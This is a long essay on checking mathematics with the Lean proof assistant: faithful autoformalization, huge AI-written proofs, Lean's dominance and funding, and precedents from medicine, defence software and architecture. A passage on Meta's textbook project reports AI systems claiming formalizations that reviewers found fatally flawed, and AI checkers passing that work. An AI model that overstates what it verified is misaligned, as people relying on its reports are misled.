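Lean's kernel has checked the answer to whether the equations can break down. It has not checked the paper's pressure bound, so anyone who wants to use that bound in another proof would have to check the written argument or have it formalized. OpenAI's description of its repository is narrower than many readers will have assumed. It describes the contents only as "formalizations of the results presented in" its papers, which allows the formal proof to reach the same theorem by a different route.

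The distinction matters more now that people publish Lean code first. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that mathematicians have begun to use Lean as a time stamp, claiming a theorem before they write an explanation. Tristan Buckmaster, who works on related equations, held back a result because its Lean verification had not finished. Once the explanation appears, readers may assume that the earlier Lean verification covers it.

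### The theorem on faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem, which they summarize as saying that faithful AI autoformalization is harder than any computational problem. Their example is a textbook that lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂, … with integer coefficients. For some e, its author defines nₑ as the least number n for which the equation pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

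The remark is trivial if nₑ exists and meaningless otherwise. For the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, nₑ does not exist, because every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. Mathlib nevertheless defines the least element of the empty set as 0, which makes r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the remark. Bastounis and colleagues call this a mistranslation and hold that a faithful translator would have refused to translate the remark.

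To refuse at the right times, the translator would have to determine for every e whether nₑ exists, which no program can do. Logicians have shown that for any computer program one can write a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops. Asking whether the equation has no solution for some n can therefore amount to asking whether a program runs forever on some input. That is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a question that no program can answer in every case. With k at least 9, no program could decide it for every e, even if it had a perfect solver of the halting problem. More elaborate definitions produce questions that are harder still, without limit.

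The theorem has little to do with the Navier–Stokes mismatches. It concerns an infinite family of definitions built to be difficult, and translating a particular paper doesn't require a method that works on all of them. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop, although no general method can decide this for every program. The theorem applies equally to human translators who follow a fixed procedure. It also rules out only a translator that always gives an answer and is never wrong, so one that sometimes reports that it cannot tell is still possible.

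A translator also doesn't need to know whether nₑ exists to translate the remark faithfully into Lean, just as one can state Goldbach's conjecture in Lean without knowing whether it is true. The translator could add the hypothesis "if there is such an n", or use a definition that requires a proof of existence before the code will compile. Bastounis and colleagues reach their conclusion because they count the existence of nₑ as part of what has to be translated. Nobody appears to have published a reply to their paper.

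They are more convincing when they warn that Lean's acceptance is no evidence of faithfulness, but they overstate the danger when they say that a single mistranslated statement in Mathlib could invalidate everything built on it. This is wrong if the statement is a theorem, because the kernel has checked a proof of the statement as written, and later proofs can safely use it. A mistranslated definition would be serious, because every theorem about it would be about something other than what readers thought.

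### Proofs too large to read

Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He downloaded the code and tried to compile it in a sandbox, but his computer soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, and the proof compiled there.

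Universities own such machines and cloud companies rent them, so the obstacle is money and trouble more than secrecy. Still, a mathematician with an ordinary laptop has to take somebody else's word that the proof compiles. An ordinary computer could probably check the doctoral student's paper, however. At the rate of Scott Armstrong's formalization, it would come to about 112,000 lines, a twentieth of Mathlib.

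Compiling a proof is still much easier than reading it. According to Anthropic, the Fermat proof contains about 533,000 small lemmas besides its theorems, and runs to about 10.5 million lines, excluding automatically generated text. At 50 lines to a page, that is 210,000 pages. Someone who read 20 pages every working day would need about 42 years to finish. A hundred people could divide the work and finish in five months, but each would have read only 1% of the argument.

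OpenAI's October manuscripts, by contrast, are unread because no specialist has been willing to read them, though one could get through most of them in a few weeks each. More volunteers or paid readers would solve that problem. They would hardly help with the Fermat code, where the only realistic remedy is a shorter proof, such as the one that soon followed Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

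Mathematicians already rely on long proofs that few of them have read. Readers took months to verify Wiles's proof, according to SiliconANGLE. Hardly anyone can have read the whole classification, and Axiom's staff had to repair parts of it. An unread Lean file is therefore more likely to be correct than an unread human proof.

One advantage of the human proof of the classification is that each contributor understood the part they wrote, so for many years somebody could answer a question about almost any page. Nobody can do that for a lemma that an AI agent wrote and no person has looked at. This matters less for Fermat, because the agents followed an exposition that number theorists had been reading for thirty years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no such exposition when it was released.

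Nobody has to read 13 million lines to know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, because comparator confirmed that the statement Anthropic proved is the same as the one in Mathlib. If an agent had given an inner lemma a misleading name, the final theorem would be unaffected, and the mistake would matter only to someone who wanted to use that lemma elsewhere. The agents on the Fermat project also kept a description of each theorem in ordinary language so that others could search for it, but the kernel does not check these descriptions.

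### Who would compare the statements

The easiest remedy is a table that lists each main theorem of a paper beside the name of its formal version and marks the theorems that have none. OpenAI could have supplied one with its manuscripts, and the 38 gaps would have been obvious on the first day. Authors would have to make the table, which would take them minutes.

Comparing the statements themselves requires someone who knows both Lean and the subject. At two hours each, the 290 would take about 15 weeks of full-time work, a small expense for an AI company. But no single person could do it, since the problems range over most of mathematics, and few fields have many Lean users. A reader puzzled by a definition would ordinarily write to the author. Benjamin Friedman complains in Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI listed only the company as author of each manuscript, so there is nobody in particular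 to ask.

Authors can test new definitions. Naskręcki advises asking whether a theorem's hypotheses can all hold together, and an author could show that they can by giving one example in Lean. The theorem about primes equal to 4 would fail this test. An author can also prove known facts about the object a new definition describes, for instance that a sporadic group has the known number of elements. Two people could write the same definition independently and prove that their versions agree, though they might share a misunderstanding.

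AI systems can help find mismatches, but their record is mixed. GPT-6 Astra described each of the two Navier–Stokes discrepancies in just over three minutes, after Bastounis and colleagues told it which estimate to look at. They still had to check its answers by hand, which they found slow and delicate. The agents at Artificial Wasteland caught thirteen overstatements, but nobody knows how many they missed.

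A project at Meta shows the risk of relying on AI alone. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, looked at a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had been formalized, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent, who looked at the algebraic geometry, found that the system had proved what Mathlib already contained and failed on everything else. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean community refuted Meta's claims. This slightly overstates the case, because the comments they quote concern only some of the 26 books, but the AI reviewers had passed work that people rejected soon after opening the files.

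None of these remedies shows that a paper's written argument is right. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that such papers need the same peer review as any others, which would lose much of the time that compulsory checking is supposed to save. As a compromise, a journal could ask authors to link every lemma that others might cite to its own formal statement. Referees would then know that each linked lemma is true and would have to read only the steps between them. Such links would have exposed the extra derivative in the Navier–Stokes paper. The doctoral student would know better than any referee whether a formal statement matches its lemma, but only after learning to read Lean.

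## Whether one system would become unavoidable

People often confuse the claim that mathematicians will need checked proofs with the claim that they will need Lean to get them. Kevin Hartnett predicted only the first in his Breaking Math interview. The doctoral student would have to learn to read Lean only if journals and referees settled on it. Mathematicians who could move their work to another system could leave one that was faulty, badly run or ill-suited to their field. If moving were so difficult that they stayed with a system they no longer wanted, which is known as lock-in, they would have to put up with its faults.

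### Lean's lead

By June 2026, Lean's developers had reported more than 250,000 installations of its editor extension and more than 9,000 GitHub projects that depend on Lean. Many Lean users are programmers, and one person can account for several installations.

Comparable figures for Rocq and Isabelle are hard to find. The software analyst firm RedMonk ranks programming languages by how many GitHub projects use them and how much they are discussed on the question site Stack Overflow. In its 2025 ranking, de Moura found Lean close to Mathematica and Smalltalk, and Rocq, listed under its old name Coq, at the bottom. He called Lean the only proof assistant in a respectable position, so Isabelle must be low on the list or missing from it. But Isabelle's users share much of their work through their own archive, which such a ranking would largely leave out.

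Lean does not lead in the amount of formal mathematics. Isabelle's archive has about twice as many lines as Mathlib, although half of them concern algorithms. Mathlib's advantage is that its contents fit together. In *The QED manifesto revisited* (2007), Freek Wiedijk thought nobody had worked out how to keep a library with many contributors well organized. The collections for Coq, Isabelle and Mizar had many contributors but little organization, while HOL Light's was well organized but mostly the work of a few people. He would believe that a library could manage both when he saw it happening. In 2020, Buzzard quoted the passage in *QED manifesto revisited*, a thread on Lean's forum, and planned to ask Wiedijk whether he could see it happening yet.

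### Why users converge

Taylor uses Lean mainly because of Mathlib, and anything he formalizes gives other analysts another reason to choose Lean. More than 50 university courses teach it, including one at Cambridge, where Isabelle was first developed. Few users learn a second system, and Farmer notes that this also makes it hard to share results with people who use another.

AI has made Lean more attractive. In *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, Lean's creator, de Moura, describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which compact, well-structured proofs make good training data, models trained on them write better proofs, and the improved library draws in more users. Google DeepMind, Harmonic and ByteDance all built systems on Lean that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at medal level. De Moura takes their choice of Lean as evidence of good design, but it could equally mean that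 they needed a large body of formal mathematics to train on and Lean had one.

He also argues that the choice of system matters more now that AI writes the proofs, because people still have to read the definitions and statements. Josef Urban, a researcher in automated reasoning, disagrees. Hales reports that in January 2026 Urban announced that AI had formalized large parts of a standard topology textbook in a proof assistant based on set theory, producing 130,000 lines in two weeks. Urban expected formalizing to become easy "regardless of which proof assistant is used". De Moura replies to such demonstrations that formalizing a chapter of topology is much easier than maintaining a library of hundreds of thousands of theorems. He is right about libraries, but the doctoral student has only one paper to formalize and could use any system that already had the necessary definitions.

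### Paulson's complaint

Paulson (2026) writes in *Why not just use Lean?* that he has been told that anyone who proposes to formalize mathematics must now explain why they are not using Lean. This reminds him of the "cultism, insularity and conformity" that made him leave Lean's family of systems 40 years ago. He doesn't say who asks for the explanation. If funders do, Lean is already slightly compulsory, since only users of other systems have to justify their choice.

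Paulson argues mainly from history that the field got where it is because people did not follow the crowd. In his account, Rocq lost the mathematicians because its users were preoccupied with constructive proofs, which show how to build any object whose existence they prove. Lean's users dropped that restriction, which most mathematicians had never wanted. If everyone had been required to use Rocq in 2015, Lean might never have attracted enough users to show that the restriction was unnecessary.

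Paulson also has technical objections to Lean. In Lean, a type can depend on a number, as in "lists of length N + 1". Lean's kernel does not automatically accept such a list where a list of length 1 + N is required, although the two lengths are equal, so the user has to convert the list. Isabelle avoids this problem because it has no such types. Paulson also prefers Isabelle's automation and its human-readable proofs.

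But he adds that people should "of course" use Lean if their colleagues do, or if Lean's libraries contain the results they need. Lock-in happens when people choose a system for reasons like these, which depend on what others have already chosen.

In the replies on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, one commenter said that Paulson had misunderstood Lean when he called its proof objects useless and a waste of memory, because Lean's kernel ignores a theorem's proof object once it has checked it. That is true of the kernel, but Lean still keeps the objects in its files. A better reply to Paulson is that independent checkers need them. Another commenter thought that network effects fade sooner than people expect, since programmers moved on from the programming language Perl despite its huge community and famous collection of shared code.

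### The QED Manifesto

An earlier attempt to put all of mathematics into one system failed. The QED Manifesto of 1994 proposed a computer system that would represent all important mathematical knowledge and check every proof. It called for hundreds of mathematicians and support from research agencies. *Politics of Representation*, a history of automation in American mathematics, contrasts it with the algebra program MACSYMA, whose designers let different modules represent mathematics in different ways. The QED group wanted everything translated into one basic logic.

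The QED project seems to have died out around 1996, according to nLab's *The QED Project*. Stephanie Dick of Simon Fraser University told Quanta Magazine that everybody loved the idea in principle, but people disagreed about which programming language to use and even whether such a project was possible. The QED manifesto had listed parochialism and a complete lack of interoperability among the possible causes of failure.

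The work was also daunting. Wiedijk, in *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker*, put a basic library at about 140 person-years, not counting the checking program, and warned that no small group could manage it alone. AI systems have since removed much of that obstacle. In September 2026 Jared Lichtman announced a project to translate "all known math into formal code", which is close to the QED group's aim. Disagreements are harder for AI to resolve. Lean's users largely avoided them because de Moura had chosen the logic before most of them arrived, and because a small group of maintainers settles disputes about the library.

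### One definition for everybody

Mathlib's maintainers decide which definitions go into the library and how to write them. They want a single version of each, because theorems about two versions of the same notion don't combine until somebody has proved that the versions agree.

Changing a definition later can break proofs even if the mathematics stays the same. Suppose the maintainers changed the definition of an even number from r + r to 2 × r. The proof that the sum of two even integers is even would survive, because its last line, `ring`, can prove the final equation in either form. But its author could have ended with this line instead:

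```lean
  exact add_add_add_comm j j k k
```

This proof cites a Mathlib lemma that (a + b) + (c + d) = (a + c) + (b + d). With j and k filled in, the lemma gives (j + j) + (k + k) = (j + k) + (j + k), which is what the old definition requires. Under the new definition the goal is 2j + 2k = 2(j + k). The lemma no longer matches, so Lean rejects the proof, and files that depend on the proof won't build until somebody repairs it. In a library with hundreds of thousands of theorems, a small change to a basic definition can break many proofs.

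Dick worries about this because mathematics is "a moving, shifting beast" whose terms constantly change. She also told Quanta that she had found many cases in which a technology drew people's attention from the mathematical problem to the behaviour of the system. Mathematicians who used Lean might, without noticing, come to prefer concepts that are easy to formalize.

Emily Riehl considers Mathlib's process largely democratic, but it has to produce one decision even where "there's not one correct decision", so some people will be unhappy. Lean and its library suit her own field, category theory, less well. She thinks mathematicians should use more than one proof assistant, but doubted that this was practical because of the effort involved. There is less reason for that doubt now that AI does most of the typing.

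Dick's and Riehl's worries would be more serious if journals required Lean. A mathematician who dislikes one of Mathlib's definitions can now ignore it, but would then have to use it or write another and prove that the two agree. Bourbaki's style spread without being required.

### Who runs Lean, and who pays

De Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO, a nonprofit that develops Lean, in August 2023. It operates within another nonprofit, Convergent Research, and employs 20 engineers. Volunteers run Mathlib, with help from staff of the Mathlib Initiative. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative share the $10 million gift from Alex Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets. The nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy and XTX have since announced another $13 million for research on AI and mathematics.

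The Mathlib Initiative is legally a programme of Renaissance Philanthropy. In *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion*, a forum thread that Massot (2025) opened, Chris Hughes quoted Johan Commelin's assurance that the volunteer maintainers would continue to decide what goes into the library. Hughes was still concerned because the Initiative would be the only legal entity with Mathlib in its name, and he expected most people to assume that it was in charge.

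Other people worry about technology companies' influence over Lean. On Lobsters, in a discussion of Paulson's essay, one commenter disliked how much control Microsoft had over popular languages, including Lean. Others replied that a nonprofit develops Lean in the open, and that Amazon, which now employs de Moura, was the company to watch. None of them gave an example of either company forcing a decision on Lean's developers.

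Loss of funding seems a more realistic danger. De Moura said in an interview with Gigante (2026), *From SMT Solvers to Lean and the Future of Automated Reasoning*, that the Lean FRO is always working to stay funded. Twenty engineers at $200,000 a year each would cost $4 million a year, which one rich donor could supply and later withdraw. Isabelle has already had this trouble. After its two senior figures retired and Munich withdrew resources, Paulson (2025), in *An Isabelle Foundation?*, told fellow developers he had heard a suggestion that the system would not survive much longer. He proposed a foundation to attract money from industry, which Amazon was pressing for because it uses Isabelle internally. If Lean's rivals close for lack of maintainers, Lean could become unavoidable without improving further.

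Lean and Mathlib both carry the Apache licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code. If the Lean FRO closed, mathematicians could legally carry on from its last version. But somebody would have to pay the engineers, and the licence gives no right to use Lean's name. The licence also lets a company build a better library on the volunteers' work in Mathlib and keep it private. Partly in response, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating Tau Ceti, an openly licensed library written entirely by AI systems. They hope that a significant part of AI formalization will happen in public and under human direction.

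### Dependence on the AI systems

Authors probably depend more on the proprietary AI that writes their proofs than on Lean. If Lean's developers stopped work, a student could still run the current version on a finished proof. If AI companies withdrew their models or raised prices beyond the student's means, writing the formal proof by hand would take months. Readers are better protected, because they need only Lean to recheck a proof.

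A single shared proof assistant makes it easier for authors to switch AI companies, because Lean accepts a correct proof from any of them. But Lean's development also depends on AI, and de Moura says that his team cannot imagine building Lean without it.

AI companies have also begun to pay for human checking. In October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. OpenAI has pledged $5 million of this and Anthropic is also a partner, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). The programme will pay mathematicians to evaluate research produced by AI, so the companies will help pay some of the people who judge their work.

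### The comparison with TeX

Mathematicians already depend on one free program, TeX. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote it in the late 1970s and gave it away. Mathematicians adopted it without a general mandate, mostly as LaTeX, and co-authors, journals and arXiv now expect it. An author may legally use something else but would find it a nuisance. This has done mathematics little visible harm, so everybody's use of one free tool is not in itself alarming.

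Lean would tie mathematicians down more tightly than TeX does. A reader of a TeX paper needs only the printed page, but a reader who wants to check a Lean proof needs Lean or another program that can check proofs in its logic. TeX also lets authors define an even number or an integral as they like, and a TeX paper doesn't stop working when somebody revises another paper. Knuth froze TeX in 1990 and afterwards only fixed mistakes, so old files mostly still work. De Moura has promised that Lean will be stable after 2026, but he hasn't promised a freeze as strict as Knuth's.

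### Ways out

Lean's export format would let a journal drop Lean's own kernel with little effort, but the exported proof is still in Lean's logic and uses Mathlib's definitions, so an Isabelle user could not cite it in an Isabelle proof.

A program could translate the proof step by step into another system's logic, and Hales cites the theoretical results that make this possible in principle. The difficulty is again with definitions. A translated theorem about real numbers would concern a copy of Lean's real numbers, rebuilt inside a system that already has its own. Somebody would have to prove that the two versions agree before combining the theorem with that system's library, and do the same for integrals, groups and everything else.

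An AI system can instead read the Lean proof and write a new one using the other system's definitions. Paulson thinks AI can easily do this with readable, well-structured proofs, so mathematicians no longer need to worry about which system they choose. A Hacker News commenter said the task suits AI because the original proof is known to be valid and the new system's checker will catch mistakes in the translation. AI can write proofs for some of Lean's rivals, as Dmitriy Traytel's summer with Isabelle showed, and Bernstein (2026) points to textbook proofs that a language model translated into HOL Light. But another commenter reported that leading models repeatedly give up on Agda, apparently because they were trained on too little Agda code. AI may therefore keep Isabelle and HOL Light usable while smaller systems fall further behind.

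The largest library move so far was from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which was not backward compatible. When de Moura began Lean 4 in 2018, Mathlib had about 40,000 lines, few enough to rewrite from scratch. By the time Lean 4 was ready, Mathlib had more than a million, and people feared a lasting split like the one between Python 2 and Python 3. Volunteers completed the move in 2023. It helped that the two systems were closely related and that almost the whole community moved together.

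AI could now do much of the work of moving Mathlib to another system. At the cost per line of the textbook that Gloeckle and colleagues formalized, translating Mathlib's 2.5 million lines would cost about $1.9 million, less than Gerko gave to Mathlib. Keeping the copy useful would be harder. Avigad and colleagues want a library that people can use to generalize results and find connections between fields, and the copy would serve that purpose only if people maintained and improved it. Isabelle has struggled to keep enough developers even without such a copy to maintain.

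A journal could accept proofs from any established system, as the *Annals of Formalized Mathematics* does. Referees would still have to read the formal statements, and an editor will usually find it easier to get a referee who reads Lean than one who reads Isabelle. Authors would soon learn that they got a faster answer by using Lean. If an author preferred Isabelle, an AI system could translate the statement into Lean or ordinary English for the referee. De Moura warns against relying on such translations, because they can introduce an error at the point where a person is supposed to check what the theorem means.

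## What happened when other fields made a tool compulsory

No mathematics journal requires a proof assistant, so nobody has seen how authors respond to such a rule. Other professions have had comparable rules for years, long enough to see how quickly people complied, what burden the rules put on them and whether the rules lasted.

### Medical journals and trial registration

Researchers once had no general duty to disclose that a clinical trial existed. If a drug failed, they could leave the result unpublished, so doctors who read the journals saw a disproportionate number of successes. A public register corrects this if researchers enter each trial before they enrol the first patient. Outsiders can then notice when a trial's results are never published, or when the researchers report a different outcome from the one they set out to measure.

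In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group from leading journals, announced that its members would stop publishing unregistered trials. Researchers who began recruiting patients on or after 1 July 2005 had to register first. Those with trials already under way had until 13 September that year to register, according to *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*.

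The editors set conditions for a register instead of naming one. *The ICMJE and URM* reports that a not-for-profit organization had to own and run it, anyone had to be able to search it online, and researchers had to supply a minimum set of facts. In 2004 only ClinicalTrials.gov, from the US Library of Medicine, met the conditions. By 2007 the editors accepted every register in a World Health Organization network, according to *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*. A mathematics journal could likewise ask for an open licence and an independent checker without naming Lean.

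Registering a clinical trial takes little work. The standard form has 20 items, and a research team already knows most of the answers, such as who is funding the trial and how many patients it plans to enroll. Drug companies and researchers resisted anyway, because they feared registration would be burdensome and stifle competition. In *Registration of clinical trials*, Bhatt (2008) calls the response since then overwhelming.

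Monthly figures from a Japanese register are less steady. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* reports that registrations peaked around the September 2005 deadline, then fell below 40 a month and stayed there for about two and a half years. Part of the peak must have been a backlog, since the deadline was for trials that had already started. From April 2007 a government grant programme also made registration a condition of applying, but monthly registrations did not begin to rise until June 2008 and rose quickly only from April 2009.

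Compliance was also far from complete, even at the journals with the most power to insist on it. A 2009 study of the ten most cited general and specialist medical journals found that 28% of their trials were unregistered. Another study found no registration for 39% of the published trials it retrieved from MEDLINE, a database that covers many less prominent journals. As a further penalty, some researchers proposed that Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many trials of a treatment, should leave out any trial published after 2010 that was not registered in advance.

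When editors discover an unregistered trial, they must either reject results that might help patients or waive the rule, because the authors cannot go back and register it before the first patient enrolled. A mathematics journal would have an easier time, since an author can formalize a proof at any point and the editor can wait for the file.

The medical editors also had to deal with registrations that met the rule in form only. They announced that they would treat an entry as inadequate if it had empty fields or uninformative terms. A Lean file can fail in the same way if it compiles but leaves out the paper's main theorem.

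Journal editors would have similar influence in mathematics. In medicine, a small group of them changed the habits of a profession without any law, because researchers need to publish in their journals, and many other journals then adopted the policy, as *Surgical trials and trial registers* notes. But complying would take mathematicians much more work. Registering a trial means filling in a form with 20 items, whereas the doctoral student might need a week or much longer to formalize the 60-page paper, even with AI.

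### Compulsory proof for military software

The closest precedent for compulsory proof itself comes from the British Ministry of Defence. In 1986 a government advisory council suggested that mathematical proof should eventually be mandatory for any computer system whose failure could kill more than ten people (MacKenzie, 1996, *Knowing Machines*). The Ministry was already working on a standard for safety-critical software, and in April 1989 a minister told Parliament that consultation would settle how far "formal methods" would be compulsory (Hansard, 1989). Formal methods involve writing down in mathematical notation what a program must do, and proving that the program does it.

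The draft that followed was controversial, according to *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*. Suppliers thought it required more formality than existing technology could deliver. The Ministry nevertheless issued Interim Defence Standard 00-55 in April 1991. For the most critical software, the standard required a formal specification, proofs about both the specification and the code, and checks by an independent team.

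The first system whose builders tried to meet every requirement was SHOLIS, which warns a ship's crew when conditions are unsafe for helicopters. Chapman, in *Industrial Experience with SPARK*, says that about eight engineers at Praxis Critical Systems developed the software in 1996 and 1997. They wrote it in SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada. King, Hammond and colleagues, in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, describe how the proofs worked:

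1. The engineers wrote a specification of about 300 pages in English and a mathematical notation called Z.
2. They proved properties of the specification, for instance that the system gives a warning whenever a sensor reading is outside the limits. This took some 150 proofs and 500 pages, mostly in the rigorous but informal style of a mathematics paper.
3. For each safety-critical part of the code, they wrote down what had to be true before it ran and what it had to achieve.
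4. A program turned these conditions into about 9,000 small statements to prove. Software proved 76% of them automatically, and the engineers proved nearly all the rest with an interactive tool.

The last of these steps resembles work with a proof assistant, and it shows that demanding formal proof of software was not absurd in the 1990s. The proofs about the specification also found faults more efficiently than any kind of testing. *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects* (Ladkin, 2016) quotes a summary of the results in which the code proofs rank behind two kinds of testing, but ahead of tests of individual parts of the program. Three of the four people who reported these figures worked for Praxis, which owned the SPARK tools, so they had an interest in the result.

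The project's engineers had also meant to write the proof conditions together with the code, but they had a deadline for handing the code over for checking and added many of the conditions afterwards. Chapman describes another team that chose SPARK to satisfy a regulator but planned to convert its code only after testing it. The conversion forced late changes to the design, and the project stalled. A journal that required formal proofs would likewise be asking authors to convert finished work. That is less of a worry now than it was then, because AI systems have formalized finished papers within days.

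The Ministry relaxed the rule before it dropped it. The second issue of the standard, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* (1997), replaced the interim version on 1 August 1997. It let suppliers leave out some techniques for less critical software if they could justify it, but it still required a formal specification at the top two of four safety levels, according to Escher Technologies, which sells formal verification tools. By September 2007 a standards catalogue listed the guidance volume, the UK Ministry of Defence's *DEFSTAN 00-55(PT2)/2(1997)* (1997), as "no longer required for the procurement of new equipment". Its replacement, Standard 00-56, gave no detailed guidance on how to argue that software is safe. Escher Technologies says that companies without a suitable civilian standard often kept using 00-55 after the requirement ended.

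### The VIPER dispute

While the Ministry was drafting 00-55, its researchers got into trouble over what counts as a proof. A team of three at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, led by John Cullyer, had designed a microprocessor called VIPER for systems where a fault could kill people. They described the chip at four levels, from what each instruction should do down to the individual logic gates. A proof that each description correctly implemented the one above it would show that the gates carried out the instructions as specified.

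Cullyer proved the first link with pencil and paper in three weeks. Avra Cohn at Cambridge then redid the proof in HOL, a proof assistant related to HOL Light, which took six months and more than a million inference steps. Her work exposed errors in the second description that Cullyer, a careful expert, had missed. For instance, the description tested whether the previous instruction was legal, when it should have tested the instruction the chip had just fetched. The actual chips did not have this fault, because Cullyer's team had written that description only for the proof.

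Cohn next tried to connect the top description directly to the third. She produced a partial proof of more than seven million steps but gave up in 1988, because finishing would have taken much more work and been of little research interest. In a 1991 review for NASA, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt give an example of what remained unproved. To add two 32-digit binary numbers, the top description produces 34 digits and the third produces 33, and both keep the last 32. An engineer can see that the answers agree, but nobody had proved the lemmas needed to confirm it formally.

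Cullyer's colleagues had checked the final link, down to the gates, by simulating the circuits on more than 6,000 test patterns, but nobody had proved that these patterns covered every case. They had also translated descriptions by hand from one formal language to another. Brock and Hunt concluded that engineers had simulated and checked VIPER extensively, but that it "has not been formally verified".

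By then people were selling the chip as proven, and *New Scientist* had called it "the mathematically perfect chip". Charter Technologies, a small English firm that had licensed the technology, sued the Ministry in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge ruled on what a mathematical proof is. In May the Ministry told Parliament that "debate among theoreticians" should not undermine the achievement and that nobody had found an error in the design. It also said that VIPER was not in use in any safety-critical system it controlled, according to Hansard (1991).

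VIPER sold poorly for reasons that had little to do with logic. MacKenzie reports that customers were reluctant to abandon microprocessors they knew, bugs included, and that VIPER was too simple and slow for many uses. Government policy also barred the Ministry from making anyone buy it. Customers evidently did not value a proof of correctness enough to accept an inconvenient product, which is weak evidence against the hope that mathematicians will adopt proof assistants voluntarily.

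Mathematicians would face the same argument over the word "proof". If a journal asked only for "a Lean proof", authors could reasonably disagree about whether it had to cover every theorem in the paper, whether it could assume published results, and which checkers had to accept it. The journal would need to settle these questions in writing before the first submission. Mathematicians would not face the problem that a chip can break or be badly made even when its design has been proved correct, because a theorem has no manufactured copy that might differ from it.

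### Electronic health records

The US government used money to get doctors off paper. The HITECH Act of 2009 offered hospitals and doctors extra payments for using electronic records that met federal standards, and later cut payments to those who did not use them. The incentives cost the government tens of billions of dollars. ONC's *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records*, from the federal office that coordinates health technology, gives the share that had adopted such records:

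| Year | Hospitals | Doctors in office practice |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% | 17% |
| 2009 | 12% | 22% |
| 2011 | 28% | 34% |
| 2021 | 96% | 78% |

The comparison is rough because the figures for 2021 count certified systems and the earlier ones count electronic records more generally. The change is too large for this to matter much, and by 2024 more than 99% of hospitals had a certified system. Adoption was already rising before the Act, and some of the growth would have happened without it. According to HIT Consultant (2013), 0.8% of office doctors sent prescriptions electronically at the end of 2006 and 53% did by January 2013, but part of that rise may have come before any payment.

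Office doctors were ahead of hospitals in adopting electronic health records in 2011, but 18 percentage points behind ten years later. The most likely reason is that a three-doctor practice has to choose, install and learn a system much as a hospital does, but has far fewer people to share the work. Mathematicians would probably divide in the same way, since a large institute could hire somebody to help its members with Lean, while a lone author at a small college would have to manage without that help.

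HITECH also let doctors choose which product to use, and in March 2013 they had more than 1,700 certified products from 941 companies to pick from. But within a decade two companies, Epic and Cerner, supplied more than half of American hospitals. Hospitals want a system that many other hospitals use, just as mathematicians want the proof assistant with the biggest library.

Near-universal adoption is also weak evidence that doctors welcome the change. Many complain that they spend hours clicking through forms and typing notes, often in the evening, which takes time from patients. Some of this is clerical work that other people used to do, much as typists once prepared mathematicians' manuscripts. A mathematician who had to supervise AI agents and check formal definitions for every paper could have a similar complaint, even if this took only a few days per paper.

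Mathematicians should expect a similarly uneven burden to the one on small practices, but not the payments. Nobody has offered authors money to formalize their own papers, and a rule without payments would probably spread more slowly and cause more resentment.

### Architects and Revit

For architects, the main issue was dependence on a program, more than the rule itself. From April 2016 the British government required shared digital models on building projects that central departments paid for. In these models, a wall is an object with data attached, such as its material and dimensions, so architects, engineers and builders can all work from the same information. The government did not specify a program, but many practices were already using Revit, owned by the American company Autodesk.

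In July 2020, 17 practices, including Zaha Hadid Architects and Grimshaw, published *An open letter that reflects customer perspectives on Autodesk in 2020* (2020). Autodesk had changed its licences so often that most of the practices surveyed had dealt with at least five kinds since 2015. Some had seen their costs rise by 70% or more. Autodesk's program Revit was 20 years old at its core and could not make proper use of modern computers. The practices called it "a constraint and bottleneck". They asked Autodesk to rebuild it from scratch, keep prices stable and make it work better with other companies' software.

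The signatories had paid Autodesk about $22 million over five years, or $4.4 million a year. Autodesk's annual revenue was then more than $3 billion, so if all of them had left, it would have lost roughly one dollar in 700. Eight other practices, according to Extranet Evolution's *Design firms demand change at Autodesk* (2020), backed the letter but kept their names off it for fear of commercial reprisals, which is a clear sign of lock-in.

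The protest had some effect on what Autodesk said. Amy Bunszel, a senior vice president, admitted that the company had underinvested in Revit's functions for architects but cited its "finite resources", Archinect reports. Two years later the architects' associations of Denmark, Norway, Finland and Iceland, with 14,000 members, sent their own letter. They thought nothing had changed, according to Day in *The Nordic letter*.

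There is little evidence that the 2016 mandate put the architects in this position. The 2020 letter never mentions it, and the Nordic associations had the same grievances even though the British rule did not bind their members. Architects probably stayed with Revit mainly because their staff knew it and their partners used it. So if a mathematics journal chose not to require Lean in order to prevent dependence, its authors might become dependent anyway.

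Mathematicians, like architects, have trouble exchanging work between programs. Architects can pass a building from one program to another through an open file format called IFC, yet in 2020 they were still asking Autodesk to support it better. Isabelle users cannot simply build on a Lean proof. Lean is free, so its users don't face the control over price that Autodesk has, but the companies selling AI systems that write Lean code could easily have it. A mathematics department whose members all needed subscriptions to these systems to meet a journal's rule would have even less bargaining power than Zaha Hadid Architects.

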